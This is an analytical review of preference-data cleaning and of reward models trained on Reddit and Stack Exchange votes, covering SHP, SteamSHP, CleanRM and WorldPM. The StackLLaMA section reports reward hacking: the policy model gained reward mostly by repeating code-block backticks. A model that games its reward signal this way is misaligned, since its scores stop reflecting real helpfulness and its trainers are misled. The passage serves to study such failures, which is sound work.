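In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 cleaning methods. They cleaned four existing datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2) without adding noise to them first. They then fine-tuned a model on each cleaned version, trained it further with DPO, and compared it with a model trained on the original data.

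The methods fall into three families. In the first, a language model, here GPT-4o, scores both answers and flags the pair if its scores disagree with the label. The second family uses reward models. One approach retrains a panel of reward models on the noisy data, as Wang and colleagues did, but with eight models. Another uses six good, publicly available reward models and flags a pair if most or all of them prefer the rejected answer. Each of these methods has one version that deletes the flagged pairs and another that flips their labels.

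The third family of methods uses rules of thumb. One rule keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, which are taken as a sign of complexity, and another picks prompts with varied tags. Others measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer. If it doesn't help, the answer may have little to do with the prompt.

The main test used Llama3-8B. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' answers, for some of the methods.

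| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Retrained panel, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Retrained panel, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of public models, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of public models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
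| Most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Deleting by majority vote of the public models ranked first on all four datasets. Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the new model's answers at least as good as the old one's. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%. The majority-vote method scored between 65% and 77%. Several methods that lowered the average reward also scored above 60%, so the average reward is the more informative measure.

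Deleting gave a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. This can happen because flipping spoils correct labels that were flagged by mistake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a panel flags 140 of those along with 120 correct ones. Deleting the flagged pairs leaves 60 wrong labels among 740, or 8%. Flipping them corrects 140 labels and spoils 120, which leaves 180 wrong among 1,000, or 18%. Flipping leaves a smaller share of wrong labels than deleting only when the panel is nearly always right about the pairs it flags. Wang and colleagues usually flipped just the bottom 10%, where the panel was more likely to be right.

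Another reason is that some pairs have no good label. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both replies to these prompts were generic or invented. Some of the flagged labels were correct. When both replies were harmful, GPT-4o had to choose one and kept the pair about half the time, while six models tended to disagree, which made removal more likely.

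The rule for complex prompts ignores the labels and discards most of the data, yet it did better than no cleaning in three of the four datasets, though only barely in one of them. A better model therefore doesn't prove that a method found wrong labels, because the method may only have selected more useful prompts. The main comparison doesn't include deleting the same number of pairs at random, which would help to separate the two effects.

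Yeh and Li then tested the majority-vote and complex-prompt methods in other settings. Across eight training algorithms and four datasets, deleting by majority vote raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases, compared with 25 for choosing complex prompts. In one of the other two majority-vote cases, the reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31. Across five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, majority voting helped every model on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but helped in only 5 of 10 cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Choosing complex prompts helped in 10 of the 20 cases.

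One of the eight algorithms was robust DPO, whose loss corrects for a fixed share, ε, of random label flips. Without cleaning, it got a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets (4.24 compared with 6.00 on HH-RLHF). The choice of ε may have been poor, or the errors in these datasets may not resemble random flips. Cleaning improved robust DPO's results on all four datasets, so the method's mathematical guarantee did not make cleaning unnecessary.

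All these scores come from other models, because nobody has a correct answer for every pair. Yeh and Li say that their benchmark can't measure how many wrong labels a method misses or how many correct ones it deletes. The public reward models and the separate scoring model may also share biases. If so, deleting the pairs that the reward models reject would raise the score without improving the answers.

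### Measured gains of SelectiveRM and CleanRM

Pan and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the two optimal transport methods, using single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs. They took the data from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. They then measured R², the share of the variation in the test labels that a model predicts. A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a model that does worse than that has a negative score.

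SelectiveRM leaves out the labels that agree least with the labels of similar answers. With 20% of the labels flipped, it raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods came close, with 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving labels out, and less came from using the text to choose which ones.

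The experiment with CleanRM was harder in one respect, because Pan and colleagues used another reward model's predictions to give each answer its own chance of a flipped label. They also set aside 5% of the training data as a clean reference set.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with a single noise rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
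| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² of the 21 denoising methods in the comparison, but several competitors had a smaller average absolute error on each dataset. The second row shows that when CleanRM used one noise rate for all answers instead of letting the rate vary, it did much worse than SelectiveRM, which has no clean labels.

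Language models trained against these reward models also improved. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 66.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses were safe after ordinary reward modeling, compared with 72.7% with SelectiveRM and 79.4% with CleanRM. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 52.2% to 64.8% with SelectiveRM and 69.6% with CleanRM. These tests measured only safety, so they don't show whether either method makes answers more correct.

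Both experiments tested the methods under favorable conditions. Every model in the main comparisons started from the internal representations of an existing reward model, which probably already separate good answers from bad ones. Pan and colleagues also chose unusually clean datasets, in which Cleanlab had flagged only 1.4% to 6.1% of labels, because a fair test needs trustworthy labels. They left out SHP, the only forum dataset in their survey and the one with the highest estimated noise.

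### Applying the results to forum votes

None of these experiments trained a model on noisy forum votes and then checked the result against trusted labels. Shen and colleagues excluded Reddit data because of Reddit's terms of service. Gao and colleagues used Reddit posts as texts to summarize, but no Reddit user voted on the summaries. PrefCleanBench contains no forum data.

Some of the findings should still apply to forum data. Chance plays a large part in votes when two answers are about equally good, so random vote noise on a forum resembles the kinds of noise that Gao and colleagues reduced by dropping close calls. A developer can't see how close two answers are in quality, but the vote margin gives a rough idea. Deleting suspect pairs probably also works better than flipping their labels, and with millions of pairs available, deleting a quarter of them does little harm.

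Biased votes are harder to correct, especially with panels trained on them. In the earlier example, the worse answer got 73% of the labels because it was posted earlier. If the text reveals which answer came first, ten reward models trained on these labels will learn the same preference and give a negative μ to the 27% of labels that are right. Flipping those labels would raise the noise rate in these pairs from 73% to 100%, and deleting them would also leave only wrong labels, in a smaller dataset. Training more models in a different order wouldn't help, since they all learn from the same votes. SelectiveRM has the same weakness, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

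Public reward models are trained at least partly on data other than the site's votes, so they are less likely to repeat the site's biases, but they have biases of their own. Most of their training data consists of chatbot replies, which tend to be longer and more polished than a good forum answer. Suppose a software library changes and an expert posts a one-line correction, which voters gradually move to the top. Reward models trained before the change may all give a higher score to the long, outdated explanation below it. A majority vote among the models would then delete the pair, even though its label is one of the few that could have added new information to the training data.

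CleanRM can avoid this problem because its clean labels can come from experts rather than voters. But experts would have to judge 750,000 pairs to label five percent of the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs used for WorldPM. A developer may need far fewer labels, and the number probably depends more on how many subjects the site covers than on how many pairs it has.

Before deleting anything, a developer could run a cheaper check by drawing 100 flagged pairs at random from one subject and asking an expert, who can't see the votes, which answer in each pair is better. If the expert sides with the voters on 30 pairs, about 30% of the deletions in that subject would remove a correct label, give or take nine percentage points. Repeating the check for answers by high-reputation users, or for corrections to old answers, would show whether the panel would delete the labels that are hardest to replace.

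## Reward models trained on selected vote pairs

Developers can also select pairs before training any model, using only the times and scores that a forum records. The best-known example is Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a set of about 385,000 preference pairs from Reddit. Other researchers have added new kinds of pairs to teach the model what votes don't capture, or told the model which community cast the votes. They all worked with real forum data, where nobody knows which labels are wrong, so how far their results can be trusted depends largely on how they tested them.

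### Keeping only the later winner

SHP covers 18 subreddits where people ask about subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. Each pair consists of two direct replies to the same post. The dataset includes a pair only if the later reply has the higher score, so that extra exposure can't explain its lead.

The preferred comment in each SHP pair should be the later one, but the first numbered criterion on Stanford's dataset card reverses this rule, requiring that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. One data field gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other, and its value is never negative. The successor dataset, SHP-2, follows the same order. In one of its records, about peer review, the label favors an answer with a score of 5 over one with a score of 2 that was posted more than six hours earlier. Anyone who rebuilt SHP from the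 numbered list would collect the pairs that the rule should exclude.

SHP also requires a score of at least 10 for the post and at least 2 for each comment. Reddit scores start at 1, so a comment with a score of 2 has one more upvote than downvotes. SHP excludes edited posts, adult content, and comments by moderators or by the person who asked. The team started from each subreddit's 1,000 top-scoring posts and searched for similar ones, so the threads are probably more popular than average. More voters reduce random noise, but the sample provides little evidence about threads with few voters. The strictly moderated r/AskHistorians supplies less than 1% of the pairs.

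The dataset includes pairs whose scores differ by any amount. The card advises developers to consider training only on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, and to limit the number of pairs from each post, for example to five. A limit keeps long threads from dominating the training data, and it reduces overfitting because the same comment appears in fewer pairs.

Reddit's extra point makes the ratio rule stricter, because 2 votes to 1 becomes a score of 3 to 2, which fails. In the earlier example of two equally good answers that average three votes each, chance alone gave one answer at least twice as many votes as the other in about 53% of cases. With the extra point and the minimum score, only about 27% of all such pairs pass. The timing rule removes half of those, leaving about 14%.

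### How the timing rule can overcorrect

The timing rule has a less obvious effect on what a reward model learns. Suppose type X answers are slightly better than type Y answers, with a true gap of 0.5, so a sound judge prefers X 62% of the time. Early posting again adds 1.5 to the log-odds of winning, and each type is posted first in half the threads.

When X comes later, it wins with probability σ(0.5 − 1.5), or 26.9%. When Y comes later, it wins with probability σ(−0.5 − 1.5), or 11.9%. The rule keeps only these wins, which are about 19% of all pairs, and X wins 69% of them. A reward model trained on the kept pairs learns a gap of log(0.269 / 0.119), or about 0.81. Without the rule, X wins 57% of the pairs and the model learns a gap of 0.30. Both models rank X first, but the learned gap is larger than the true gap of 0.5 with the rule and smaller without it.

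Suppose that X comes first in 80% of threads, perhaps because people who know the subject reply sooner. X wins from the later position in 0.2 × 26.9% = 5.4% of all pairs, and Y in 0.8 × 11.9% = 9.5%. Y is therefore the preferred answer in 64% of the kept pairs, and the model learns to score Y higher. The raw votes, which favor X in 76% of pairs, would have given the right order.

SHP's selection rule discards every pair in which the earlier answer won, even when it deserved to. If early answers on Reddit tend to come from more skilled users, as they may on Stack Overflow, a reward model trained on SHP could undervalue whatever those answers have in common. A developer could compensate by giving more weight to the kept pairs won by the kinds of answers that usually come early, but would need the discarded pairs to estimate those weights.

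The preferred comment in SHP is also always the later one. Later comments sometimes refer to earlier ones, for example to correct or add to them, and a reward model could learn to favor phrases that make these references, whether or not they improve the comment.

### SteamSHP

Stanford's researchers used SHP to train two preference models, SteamSHP-Large with 780 million parameters and SteamSHP-XL with 3 billion. Each takes a post and two replies and outputs the letter of the reply it predicts is better. A developer can score a single reply by comparing it with an empty one. Ranking replies by these scores instead of comparing them directly lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

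Stanford NLP reports in *SteamSHP-Large* that it trained the model on 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. The team kept SHP pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, took no more than five per post, and added helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. It says this worked better than using all the pairs. In the dataset card's example from a cooking forum, the selected pairs gave higher accuracy on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5. Since the model improved even on pairs with close scores, the discarded pairs probably hurt training more than they helped. However, the comparison changed the score ratio and the limit per post together, so it can't show which helped.

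SteamSHP-XL chose the preferred reply in 72.8% of test pairs, and the smaller model did so in 72.0%. According to *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, the test set included HH-RLHF as well as SHP and left out about 10% of examples because they were too long. The smaller model's accuracy ranged from 66.6% on r/AskBaking to 82.3% on r/AskSocialScience. The lower accuracy on r/AskBaking doesn't show that its users vote less carefully, because the test set included pairs in which the preferred reply led only narrowly, and these are harder to predict.

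They don't show how often the model scores a correct answer higher either. The dataset card warns that the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no sources. It also warns about herding, in which high scores attract more upvotes, as Muchnik and colleagues demonstrated. The timing rule can't prevent this, because a later comment can also get a lucky first vote. Models trained on SHP may therefore poorly predict what people would choose if they voted without seeing the scores.

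### A reward model that favored code blocks

Hugging Face took a simpler approach in StackLLaMA, a demonstration of reinforcement learning with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The company inferred preferences from Stack Exchange scores without a timing rule. Its *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. *StackLlama*, its account of the project, adds that the developers took at most ten pairs per question.

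The reward model learned that answers with code blocks usually rank higher. During reinforcement learning, the reward sometimes jumped suddenly, and the developers found that the language model was mostly repeating the three backticks that mark a code block. They saw this fairly rarely and expected the penalty for moving away from the reference model to generally prevent it.

Good answers on a programming site often contain code, so the votes may have been right. The reward model had learned to use code as a clue to quality, which works when the answers come from people who want to help but fails once a language model can produce code without helping. Cleaning the labels might not fix this. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such clues before training. The method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's internal representation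 into separate features, to find which features preference labels reward. Across seven datasets, it identified a small number of features that people can interpret.

### Adding pairs that votes can't supply

Forum users are also never asked to compare a good answer with an answer to a different question, or with one written by a chatbot. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) constructed such pairs and added them to votes from Stack Exchange.

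They started with 905,000 questions that had at least two answers. Each question needed at least one answer with a positive vote score, and at least one pair in which the higher-scoring answer had 30% more upvotes than the other. As described, this threshold selects questions rather than pairs. The Python thread would qualify because of answer A's misleading lead. If the threshold were applied to each pair, it would remove the thread's only correct label, B over C, because their scores are 12 and 11.

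The loss takes the size of the lead into account:

loss = max(0, λ − (r_preferred − r_rejected)), where λ = log₁₀(votes for preferred / votes for rejected).

A pair stops affecting training once the score gap reaches the margin λ. In the Python thread, λ is 0.52 for A over B, 0.56 for A over C and 0.04 for B over C. The margin helps with random noise because a pair with a narrow vote lead requires only a tiny score gap. It doesn't help with a misleading answer that has many votes. If A were such an answer and the model already scored B above it, the label "A over B" would still affect training at full strength until A's score was 0.52 above B's.

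Rosset and colleagues then added five kinds of pair:

- *Off-topic answers.* For each question, they found ten related questions and used their answers as bad examples, about 40 in all. They drew popular answers more often, so that the bad examples would be as well written as the good ones and the model would have to read the question.
- *Answers without evidence.* ChatGPT answered once with passages from a web search and once from memory, and the answer with evidence counted as better.
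- *Corrupted answers.* ChatGPT split a good answer into separate claims, made each claim false but believable, and joined them into a fluent text again.
- *Answers from irrelevant evidence.* ChatGPT wrote one answer from relevant passages and another using only poorly matched ones.
- *Combined answers.* ChatGPT merged the two answers with the most votes. The result counted as better than any answer with fewer votes than both.

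Pairs that involve ChatGPT have no votes, so they got a fixed margin of 0.25, the same margin a human answer gets when it has 78% more votes than the other answer in its pair.

The researchers checked whether people agreed with these pairs. The first row of the table is a comparison from the votes themselves.

| Answer that should be better | Answer that should be worse | Pairs | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
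| Top-voted human answer | Worst human answer to the same question | 134 | 79.1% |
| Top-voted human answer | Answer to a related question | 422 | 73.9% |
| ChatGPT with evidence | ChatGPT without evidence | 556 | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT with evidence | Corrupted answer | 556 | 74.5% |
| ChatGPT with relevant evidence | ChatGPT with irrelevant evidence | 200 | 89.0% |
| Combined answer | Top-voted human answer | 249 | 80.3% |

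They removed any type of pair on which the judges agreed less than 70% of the time. This rule removed the direct comparison between answers with and without evidence, because ChatGPT could often answer without searching. ChatGPT's answer with evidence could still serve as the better answer in other pairs, such as those with an off-topic answer.

The 79.1% in the first row doesn't mean that about 21% of vote labels are wrong. The answers in each pair came from opposite ends of a thread, where votes should be most reliable, and with 134 pairs the figure could be off by seven percentage points. The judges also made mistakes. They preferred the top-voted answer to one written for a different question only 73.9% of the time. If nearly all those off-topic labels were right, the judges were wrong about a quarter of the time, which would be enough to explain all their disagreement with the votes.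 Their error rate could be lower, since some answers to related questions may have been useful. GPT-4, which rated the same pairs, agreed with the labels in 94.0% and 93.1% of cases.

### What the ranking tests measured

Rosset and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model on different combinations of these pairs. Each resulting model then ranked all the answers to held-out questions. The score for a question is 1 if the model ranked the answer with the most votes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The table shows the average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), multiplied by 100.

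The other two columns don't use votes. WebGPT contains pairs of answers that a language model wrote using web search, and a person chose between the answers in each pair. For the last column, at least three judges compared various language models' answers to difficult research questions. In both columns, guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Stack Exchange, MRR | Reddit's r/ELI5, MRR | WebGPT, accuracy | Agreement with judges |
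|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer answer | 15.0 | 6.2 | 56.7% | – |
| StackLLaMA's reward model | 26.8 | 8.3 | 56.1% | – |
| Votes only | 31.2 | 11.1 | 51.1% | 38.3% |
| Votes and off-topic answers | 64.3 | 54.5 | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| The same, plus answers with evidence | 65.5 | 55.1 | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Votes and all five additions | 64.6 | 53.6 | 58.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4, shown all the answers at once | 45.5 | 39.6 | – | 65.4% |

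Adding off-topic answers to the training data more than doubled the MRR on Stack Exchange, from 31.2 to 64.3. But the researchers also added off-topic answers to the test, where each question had an average of 3.6 real answers and about 40 from related questions. If every question had three or four real answers, a model that ranked them above the off-topic ones, but in random order, would score about 56. Most of the gain could therefore come from learning to recognize answers to the wrong question, which is unrelated to errors in the votes. A test on the real answers alone would show whether the model had also become better at ranking them.

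StackLLaMA's low score probably has the same cause. Both answers in each of its training pairs responded to the same question, so it could learn to rank them without checking whether they were relevant. Rosset and colleagues take its result as a sign that the quality of the training signal matters more than the size of the model. The WebGPT test, which has no planted off-topic answers, supports this less strongly. StackLLaMA scored 56.1% on that test, within two points of the small model trained on all the additions, and neither did much better than a rule that picks the longer answer.

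The comparison with judges shows a more serious problem with votes. The model trained only on votes agreed with the judges 38.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. It tended to rank answers from text-davinci-003, an older and weaker model, first and GPT-4's answers low. Adding off-topic answers to the training pairs lowered agreement slightly, to 34.2%, although it had doubled the MRR. Agreement rose above chance only when the training pairs included chatbot answers.

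Rosset and colleagues suggest three reasons why the votes-only model failed: chatbots write in a different style from forum users, the votes are noisy, and Stack Exchange threads rarely contain irrelevant answers. The results fit the first reason best. Random noise should push agreement toward 50%, so a score well below that requires a systematic preference. That preference need not come from bad votes, because forum users had never voted on chatbot text. A developer who uses a forum-trained reward model to score a chatbot's output faces the same mismatch, even if every vote was right. Rosset and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a language model, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

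### How much noise is disagreement between communities?

When a model is trained on many forums, the labels may also be inconsistent because voters in different forums prefer different things. Kumar and colleagues tested this with ComPO (community preference optimization), which puts the subreddit's name in front of each question. Their data covers 187 subreddits in five subject areas. They applied SHP's timing and ratio rules, took at most five pairs per thread, and removed pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other.

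Including the forum's name made votes only a little easier to predict. It should have helped much more if different tastes explained much of the apparent noise.

| Subject area | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 0.3% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 0.9% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 2.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 3.1% |
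| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 3.3% |

At least 96% of the errors remained in every area when the model was given the subreddit's name. The reduction in errors is closer to a minimum for the noise that comes from differences between communities. A post about gun laws often reveals which forum it comes from, so a model may be able to infer the forum without the name. Kumar and colleagues found evidence for this in a later test, where the name helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the post. A 7-billion-parameter model may also fail to learn each forum's taste from a few thousand pairs.

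Reddit publishes only vote totals, which don't show disagreement within a community. A comment that everyone mildly liked can have the same score as one that divided the community. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each community as if its members shared the same preferences.

The subreddit's name had a larger effect on generated answers. The researchers used DPO to train one language model with subreddit names and one without, then asked GPT-4 which model's answer would get more upvotes in the given subreddit. GPT-4 chose the model trained with names in 55% of cases for gender and sexuality, 56% for science, 57% for finance, 60% for politics and 62% for history. When the researchers gave that model the name of a random subreddit from the same area, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with its answers for the correct subreddit.

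These results show that the model had learned something about each forum, but GPT-4 may have favored answers that fit a stereotype of conservatives or historians over answers those users would like. Human raters gave some support to the model with names, preferring it in 46.5% of cases across eight subreddits and the model without names in 37.1%, with the rest ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative (50.6% to 27.6%), and the results for history were mixed. Only 58% of the raters were at least occasional users of the subreddit they judged, and the others spent five to ten minutes reading it first.

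A developer who wants correct answers can easily add the forum's name, which may stop a joke's success in one subreddit from leading the reward model to favor jokes in every forum. Adding the name can't correct a mistake that the whole forum shares.

### Recent uses of SHP

Stanford researchers released SHP-2 in July 2023. *SHP-2* reports 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas and adds Stack Exchange to Reddit as a source. It includes Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, since users there often vote down wrong answers. These answers are useful as bad examples, but the advice about score ratios makes no sense for them. The ratio of a score of 6 to a score of −2 is −3, which doesn't measure how much better the first answer is.

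Researchers still use the original dataset, and some use SteamSHP to measure success. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on SHP pairs from four subreddits and measures alignment with SteamSHP-Large. SteamSHP-Large was trained on votes from the same four subreddits, so it probably scores responses higher when they reproduce the voters' habits, good or bad. It also predicts those votes imperfectly, with accuracy of 66.6% on r/AskBaking, 68.4% on r/AskPhilosophy, 71.5% on r/AskEngineers and 74.4% on r/AskAcademia.

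Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select SHP pairs in almost the opposite way to the ratio rule. They compute a DPO score for both answers using a language model that has already had preference training. The score measures how much that training raised the answer's probability. They subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest difference. They argue that a model learns most from pairs that are hard for it.

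The lowest gaps are negative, meaning the existing model prefers the answer the voters rejected. Qi and colleagues describe negative gaps as undesirable, but their method ranks these pairs first, while the cleaning methods in PrefCleanBench would delete them. Selecting these pairs concentrates the errors if the voters were wrong, but keeps the labels a new model could learn from if the existing model was wrong.

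On SHP, a reward model trained on the selected 10% of pairs scored 70.6 on RewardBench, compared with 70.1 for the full dataset and 68.8 for a random 10%. Qi and colleagues call these scores averages of the four categories, but the simple averages are 70.0, 69.4 and 65.8, which puts the random sample further behind. The selected pairs did better on difficult chat questions and slightly worse on reasoning. Language models trained with DPO had length-corrected win rates of 17.9% with the selected pairs, 17.8% with the full dataset and 16.6% with the random sample.

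The share of pairs that Qi and colleagues kept mattered more. The RewardBench score was 62.8 when they kept only the lowest 5%, rose to 71.1 at 15%, and fell to about 70 at 30% and above. Many wrong labels among the most extreme disagreements could explain the low score at 5%. The 19,000 pairs may also have been too few, and they did not test a random 5% to rule this out.

They didn't compare their method with the ratio rule either. A fair comparison would select the same number of SHP pairs by score ratio, by reward gap and at random, train a reward model on each set, and test the models against expert judgments as well as RewardBench. WorldPM tests vote margins, but it uses far more data and chooses pairs differently.

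## Preference pre-training on millions of forum votes

Preference pre-training uses nearly all of a forum's votes, whereas selection rules discard most of them. A developer trains a reward model on millions of forum pairs, noise included, and then trains it further on a small set of carefully labelled pairs. The developer hopes that random errors will average out over so many pairs and that the second stage will correct any systematic errors the model learned from the votes.

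### The 2021 experiment

Anthropic researchers proposed the method in Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

Answers with negative votes got a score of −1. Each question supplied one pair of answers with different scores, and questions without such a pair were skipped. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

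Rounding removes some random noise. The two equally good answers in the earlier example, which average three votes each, have different raw votes 83% of the time but different rounded scores only 56% of the time. However, the rounding boundaries are arbitrary, so an answer with 11 votes gets the same score as one with 21 but a different score from one with 10. Acceptance also has a large effect, because it adds 1 to the score, which is like doubling the votes. In the Python thread, A scores 6, and B and C both score 4. The tie rules out the pair B over C, the only one with a correct label, so any pair from this thread would be wrong.

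Askell and colleagues added 1.1 million pairs from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the preferred text was the version left after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

The researchers then changed the form of the pairs. The model learned to score A higher with the word "GOOD" in front than with "BAD" in front, and the reverse for B, so it judged each text separately as good or bad instead of comparing the two. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models that had learned these labels were about five percentage points more accurate than models that had learned the original rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about two points.

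Their explanation is that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking if the next dataset ranks things differently. To test this, they trained models on scrambled versions of a ranking of made-up symbols, then fine-tuned them on the original ranking. The more they scrambled the ranking, the more fine-tuning pairs the model needed, and pre-training on a heavily scrambled ranking was worse than no pre-training. Pre-training on good/bad labels worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled ranking.

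Converting ranked pairs of answers into labels for each answer can add noise. When a correct answer ranks below a slightly better one, the order of the pair is right, but the correct answer still gets the label "BAD".

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned models to choose between summaries, pick the most likely continuation of an everyday event, and make several kinds of moral judgment. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pre-training clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it helped the large models less. These tasks have little in common with Stack Exchange, so the large models must have learned something more general than which programming answers get votes.

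### Why the votes weren't enough by themselves

These gains depended on adding a language-modelling loss during pre-training. This loss trains the model to predict the text of the preferred answer, as in supervised fine-tuning.

Askell and colleagues compared the preference loss, the language-modelling loss and both together by pre-training on Reddit data and fine-tuning on two of the tasks. With the preference loss alone, the model did better than one without preference pre-training when there were very few fine-tuning pairs, but worse when there were more. The language-modelling loss alone made little difference. The model did best with both losses. The other forum data gave similar results.

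They guess that the preference loss alone teaches a model "trivial" features, such as text length or how often certain words occur, which can help predict votes on one forum but be useless elsewhere. Training the model to predict the text as well may push it towards features more closely related to the text's meaning. They did not measure how much their models relied on length, so in 2021 this was only a hypothesis.

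Predicting the preferred text brought no gain by itself, so the comparisons must have contributed something. Comparisons also helped when only one of the two texts was written by a person. In another experiment, the researchers kept the preferred Reddit comment and replaced the other with text from a language model. This version transferred better to the everyday-event task and somewhat better to the summaries, possibly because both tasks include machine-written text.

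### Which forum's votes transfer best

Wang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team applied the idea on a larger scale in WorldPM, released in May 2025, and counted acceptance as one extra upvote. The table below gives the full results of their forum comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and 800,000 pairs from each forum. PPE-Human contains choices by visitors to a chatbot comparison site, and PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. GPT-4 made most of the RMB labels, with some human checking. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, reasoning and safety.

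| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
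| ArmoRM, an existing open reward model | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

A model trained only on votes on mathematics did about as well as one trained on the whole network, so what transfers seems to depend little on the subject of the questions.

Wang and colleagues filtered the data by deleting every pair in which Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes. This closed the gap between Quora and Stack Exchange. They infer that Stack Exchange's stricter moderation had already made its votes more reliable. The gains were again small when they repeated the test on two million Stack Exchange pairs, using two different reward models as filters.

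However, filtering can't show which votes were wrong, because it only keeps labels that match the reward model's choices. Wang and colleagues also trained models on the deleted pairs, whose labels all contradict the reward model. These models scored only 15.8% to 20.3% on RewardBench, so they usually chose the worse answer. Reversing their choices would have given scores of about 80% to 84%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should treat apparent contradictions in forum data as genuine human preferences rather than assume that the data contains noise. Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* model card adds that forum votes have their own logic, which a powerful model can discover even where people can't see it.

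This argument applies only to a trainer who wants to predict votes. On PPE-Objective, models trained on the deleted pairs ranked the incorrect answer higher about 65% of the time. A trainer who wants correct answers should treat such labels as harmful, even if people voted sincerely. Some of the deleted votes may still have been right, since training on any set of labels that all contradict a good reward model would teach the opposite of that model's rankings. A large model can also learn the pattern behind a bias, such as voters' preference for early answers.

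### What improved with fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues then collected about 15 million unfiltered pairs from Stack Exchange and used them to train models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on each pair only once, which limits how far it can memorize wrong labels. Many labels were probably wrong, because most Stack Exchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes and a difference of one vote was enough to form a pair.

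The results depended on the kind of test:

- *Adversarial tests* contain answers with a planted flaw, such as a factual error, or well-written answers that miss the point. The loss fell steadily with more training data at all three model sizes.
- *Objective tests* have known correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest model improved on all six.
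- *Subjective tests* record which answer people or GPT-4 liked better. More training data brought no steady improvement at any size, and sometimes the loss rose.

The first two results are good evidence that a model can learn something about correctness from noisy votes. They also fit the theory that random label flips don't change the order of the scores. They don't show that the bias in the votes disappeared, because a model can get better at spotting errors and still favour the kinds of answers that tend to be posted early.

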